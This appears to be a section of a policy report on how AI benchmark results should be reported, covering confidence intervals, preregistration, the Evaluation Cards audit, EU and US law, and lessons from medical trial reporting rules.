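*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that CAISI wants testers to give confidence intervals or standard errors. Since either is acceptable, readers can interpret a table only if it also states which one it uses. CAISI also suggests that testers consider publishing the result for each question, which would let outsiders make paired comparisons. CAISI did neither in the main table of its GLM-5.2 assessment six months later.

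ISED is firmer, proposing confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. Those are the Wilson interval's limits, which Bowyer and colleagues found reliable on short tests. The usual formula would give 76% to 90%.

ISED compares this model with one that gets 87 right, and suggests that overlapping intervals may leave no reason to think either is better. ISED's caution is sound here, although overlap is a poor reason for it. Even if the second model got everything right that the first did, plus four more, the evidence would be weak, because two equally good models that differ on four questions would split them four to none, in one direction or the other, one time in eight.

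The International Network recommends a power analysis, which calculates how small a gap a test could detect. But its guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, so a tester could follow all of it and still announce a half-point lead without a margin of error. The guidance also leaves tests of agents to other guidance, although many of the results that officials care about now come from those tests.

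The number of times to run a test is disputed. CAISI's draft treats repeated attempts mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers argue that repetition should be a basic requirement for agents, and say they run each task five times. Their reason differs from the one Zhou and colleagues tested. Repetition may barely narrow the interval for new tasks, but it shows whether a model fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones. Consistent failures are easier to manage because a buyer can avoid using the model for those tasks.

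### Leaks, missing results and preregistration

ISED goes furthest on contamination. It warns that withholding a small sample of questions would not help much, because developers can use the published ones to generate more training material. It wants testers to withhold a large proportion and compare scores on the published and withheld questions. This protects well against leaks, but it prevents outsiders from checking the withheld questions, and such checks have found many faults in public answer keys.

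The lists are weaker on selective reporting. ISED asks testers to state the purpose of a test and any conflict of interest, but its list has no item for results a developer left out. A company could run twelve benchmarks, report only eight with an uncertainty interval for each, and still satisfy the list.

Preregistration could close that gap. Before running anything, the tester publishes a dated plan that names the models, tests, settings and analysis. If the plan lists twelve benchmarks and the report has eight, readers can ask about the other four. In 2025, Carro, Burnell and colleagues drafted a preregistration protocol for AI called PREP-Eval. It has had little visible effect so far. *Evaluation Cards* has a field for a link to a preregistered plan, but the field is empty for all 635 benchmarks in its collection.

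A plan also helps only if the tester doesn't already know the results. A developer can run twelve public benchmarks privately and then register the eight with the best scores. Preregistration therefore suits outside testers, who often get a model late, and tests whose questions the developer doesn't have. CAISI commits to its benchmarks in advance, which has much the same benefit, but without a public, dated plan, outsiders have to trust that it did.

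### Who the reports are for

In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), The Box Commons, which promotes independent credentials for AI agents, objects that the advice on qualifying claims in CAISI's draft concerns communication among technical people. Insurers already use test results to price cover for companies that operate AI, and an underwriter may not know what a confidence interval is. The Box Commons wants guidance on turning statistics into summaries of risk.

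Staufer and colleagues ask for an executive summary that covers both the process and the result. Experts they interviewed said that auditors use evaluation reports more than policymakers do, because policymakers have little time and read at a high level. The team also scored 20 reports on leading models from 2023 to 2025, giving two points for full disclosure of an item, one for minimal disclosure and zero for none. The average score was 0.86. The lowest average, 0.15, was for integrity, which covers how the auditors were chosen and paid. None of the reports included the conditions that would make its findings out of date, such as a change to the model.

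These scores measure disclosure alone. A report that admitted having no outside review, and explained why, would get full marks for that item.

### How Evaluation Cards works

*Evaluation Cards* presents software that collects existing results and benchmark descriptions and puts them into a common format. It is meant to get around the problem that people don't fill in new forms, because testers don't have to write another document.

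To decide what the format should contain, the team screened 748 papers and kept 52, from which two reviewers extracted 730 recommendations. The team then held 12 interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff between February and April 2026. The abstract gives the number of interviews as 10, but the main text gives 12 and refers by label to five policy participants and seven technical ones. The abstract also gives 101,843 results, while the main text gives 101,955, probably because the collection was still growing. This difference of about 0.1% is too small to affect any of the findings.

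The website attaches four signals to its records:

- *Reproducibility* shows whether the basic settings for repeating a test are there. These are the temperature and the maximum length of the output, with further settings for agents.
- *Completeness* is the share of 28 fields with an entry, including the purpose of the benchmark and its known limitations.
- *Provenance* shows whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and lists risks associated with the benchmark.
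- *Comparability* warns of differences when the same model has more than one result on the same benchmark.

The comparability warning appears when scores differ by more than 5%, regardless of how many questions the test has. *Evaluation Cards* acknowledges that this ignores sampling variance. On a test of 30 problems, two extra correct answers create a 6.7-point difference and trigger a warning, though chance could easily produce a gap that size. If two groups measure the same model at 70% and 73% on 5,000 questions, no warning appears, even though the gap is more than three standard errors and almost certainly comes from a difference in setup. A threshold based on the standard error would fix both cases.

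Visitors see a plain-language view unless they switch to the research view. If the temperature setting is missing, the plain-language view shows "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Each benchmark has a short note on what it measures, its main caveat and its intended users. All the policy interviewees had said policymakers need clear takeaways.

The plain-language view may be harder to act on than it looks. Comparability warnings in the research view give the size of the gap and the settings that differed. The plain-language view replaces these details with a general caveat, similar to the wording that reduced trust the most in van der Bles and colleagues' experiments. The interviewees liked the site, and one said it saved a great deal of time, but that doesn't show they read it correctly. The team was still planning wider usability tests when it published.

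### The guides for policymakers and journalists

The EvalEval research coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* recommends that officials open a model's page on the coalition's site, note how much of the record is documented ("14 / 39 reported" in the example), and check which results come from outsiders and which risks nobody tested. A blank means only that nobody reported a result, not that the model scored low or is safe. The site doesn't rank models, so officials can't cite it to claim that one is the best or the safest.

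EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Journalists* presents the same checks as a three-minute routine. It advises reporters to replace "Model X is the best" with a statement that the model has the highest self-reported score on a named benchmark. It also advises them to note when no independent result exists and to include the date of the data.

The Kimi K3 coverage mistakenly compared Arena's votes with CAISI's benchmarks. Checking for independence wouldn't have prevented this, because both came from outside parties. The routine's check on whether two scores are comparable would have helped, as would the note on what each benchmark measures.

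The journalists' guide is unfair to testers when it describes an undisclosed detail as "a claim deliberately not made". According to the paper itself, a tester may omit a field by choice or because nobody recorded the information. A reporter who sees a blank field can write that the setting is missing, but needs other evidence to call the omission deliberate.

### What the audit found

The team applied its format to 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the settings needed to repeat the test. Of the two basic settings, maximum output length was missing from 95.6% and temperature from 93.9%. Outsiders therefore usually can't rerun a published test exactly. The scores may still be right, and a missing temperature may matter little on a long multiple-choice test.

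The team also looked at 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. This comparison is fairer than the overall totals because both sides reported on the same models and tests.

Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark, so those results had no second measurement to check them against. The paper reports that results disagreed by more than 5% in 7.2% of the pairs with several reporters, but in 51.9% of the 181 cases in which different organizations had results on the same metric. The second figure is the better guide to how often comparable results differ, though 181 cases is a small sample and outsiders may be more likely to retest a score that looks wrong.

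The finding on benchmark documentation needs more caution. The median benchmark had three of its 28 fields filled (10.7%), but the software found a ready-made description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median benchmark is almost certainly among the two thirds without one, and some of those may be well documented in papers that the software never matched to them.

### What the law requires in December 2026

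The EU has the most detailed rules. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods. They must also document the results, the metrics and how they identified limitations. The European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The Act's provisions on these models don't mention confidence intervals or standard errors.

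Developers can voluntarily follow a July 2025 code of practice to show that they comply. The International Network notes that an appendix to the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result is sound for the test as the developer ran it. The code's examples of evidence for internal validity include adequate sample sizes and measures of statistical significance and power.

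This comes closer than any of the other rules to requiring uncertainty reporting, but it is still far from requiring an error bar in every comparison. The code applies only to companies that sign it, and Meta declined to in 2025. It covers tests for severe risks, so it doesn't apply to a table of coding scores published at a model's launch. The full reports go to the Commission's AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary. A European regulator may therefore see the statistics behind a safety claim that a legislator knows only from the press.

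California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. The summaries must include the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In an extreme case, that might cover a developer hiding how little testing supported a safety claim, but the law sets no statistical standard.

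New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for third parties to repeat them. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's.

Everything at the federal level is voluntary so far, including NIST's program of held-out tests, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reported, and the guidelines that NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the center's tasks. In August, the White House said it had finalized a framework for testing advanced models. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had disclosed neither the document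 nor the metrics. Officials abroad need to know what the testers measured to judge a result under that framework.

Six companies have also agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These standards could include rules on how to report test results, but "internal controls" usually means procedures for managing risk inside a company, so a company could have excellent controls and still publish results without error bars.

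None of these laws obliges anyone who publishes a comparison of models to give a margin of error.

### Do reporting rules change practice?

Medicine has tried both voluntary guidelines and legal duties. CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomized trials, dates from 1996, and many medical journals endorse it. A 2012 Cochrane review by Turner and colleagues combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Reporting was better in endorsing journals on 25 of 27 measures, though the difference was statistically significant on only five. The largest of these differences concerned whether researchers had concealed which treatment the next patient would get. In endorsing journals, 45% of trials described this adequately, compared with 22% elsewhere.

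That is encouraging, but endorsing journals may also have had better editors and stronger submissions, and few of the evaluations adjusted for such differences. Even in those journals, more than half of the trials fell short on that item.

A randomized experiment at the journal PLOS ONE gave a less hopeful result (Hair, Macleod and Sena, 2019). It included 1,689 manuscripts on animal research. The journal requested a completed reporting checklist for some of them, but nobody made sure that the papers matched their checklists. The request did little, and no accepted paper in either group complied fully with the guidelines.

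The evidence for preregistration is more striking. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large heart and lung trials funded by the US government. Before 2000, 17 of 30 found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Treatments and trial methods also changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop. But the drop is what one would expect if researchers had previously chosen the outcome that looked best, which is much like choosing the best of several benchmarks.

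A legal requirement to report doesn't guarantee compliance either. American law requires many clinical trials to post their results within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that 41% of 4,209 trials had posted results on time and 64% had posted them at all. The regulator had the power to fine noncompliant sponsors but had not used it.

These cases suggest that reporting rules work better when somebody checks compliance. Medical journals can refuse papers that break their rules, but no editor can refuse a model announcement that a company publishes on its own website. In AI, the closest equivalents to journals are conferences, leaderboards and large customers. Conference reviewers can insist on error bars in papers, and Arena can withhold a score if a developer won't confirm which model was tested.

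### The case for and against making it compulsory

The best argument for making reporting standards mandatory is that developers disclose so little now. A company that publishes a weak result, or reports a wide uncertainty interval alongside a narrow lead, is at a disadvantage if its rivals don't do the same. Holding all developers to the same rule would remove that disadvantage.

Much of what readers need would cost testers almost nothing to report, which weakens the objection that reporting standards are too expensive. A tester that has run a benchmark already knows how many questions it asked, how many attempts it allowed and what its ± figures mean. New measurements do cost money. Running every task five times, as the Princeton researchers do, takes about five times the computing. The International Network treats it as an open question whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice.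 Staufer and colleagues warn that even thorough paperwork could burden small auditors, so a rule that applied equally to everyone could reduce the number of independent tests, which is already too low.

The animal research experiment showed that box-ticking is a danger. A company could print a correct interval on every score and still report only the tests on which its model did best. ISED also warns that overly rigid standards can encourage gaming. Spot checks would help more than a longer reporting form. An auditor could pick ten published scores and ask for the question-by-question results behind them.

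The methods are also still changing. NIST's *New Report*, which announces the statistical models in AI 800-3, warns that common ways of analyzing benchmarks may rely on unstated assumptions. A law that copied the usual formula in 2024 would have made ±0.0 the official margin for a perfect score on 30 problems. This is a strong argument against prescribing a formula, but a weaker one against requiring disclosure of the number of questions and attempts, the meaning of each margin, the full list of tests run and any known faults. Readers could then recalculate the margin when a better method became available.

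A government can begin without a new law. When it invites bids for an AI system, it can ask each bidder for those same facts and for the question-by-question results on any benchmark the bid cites. A bidder that refused could lose marks or the contract, which is a stronger incentive than any of the voluntary lists.
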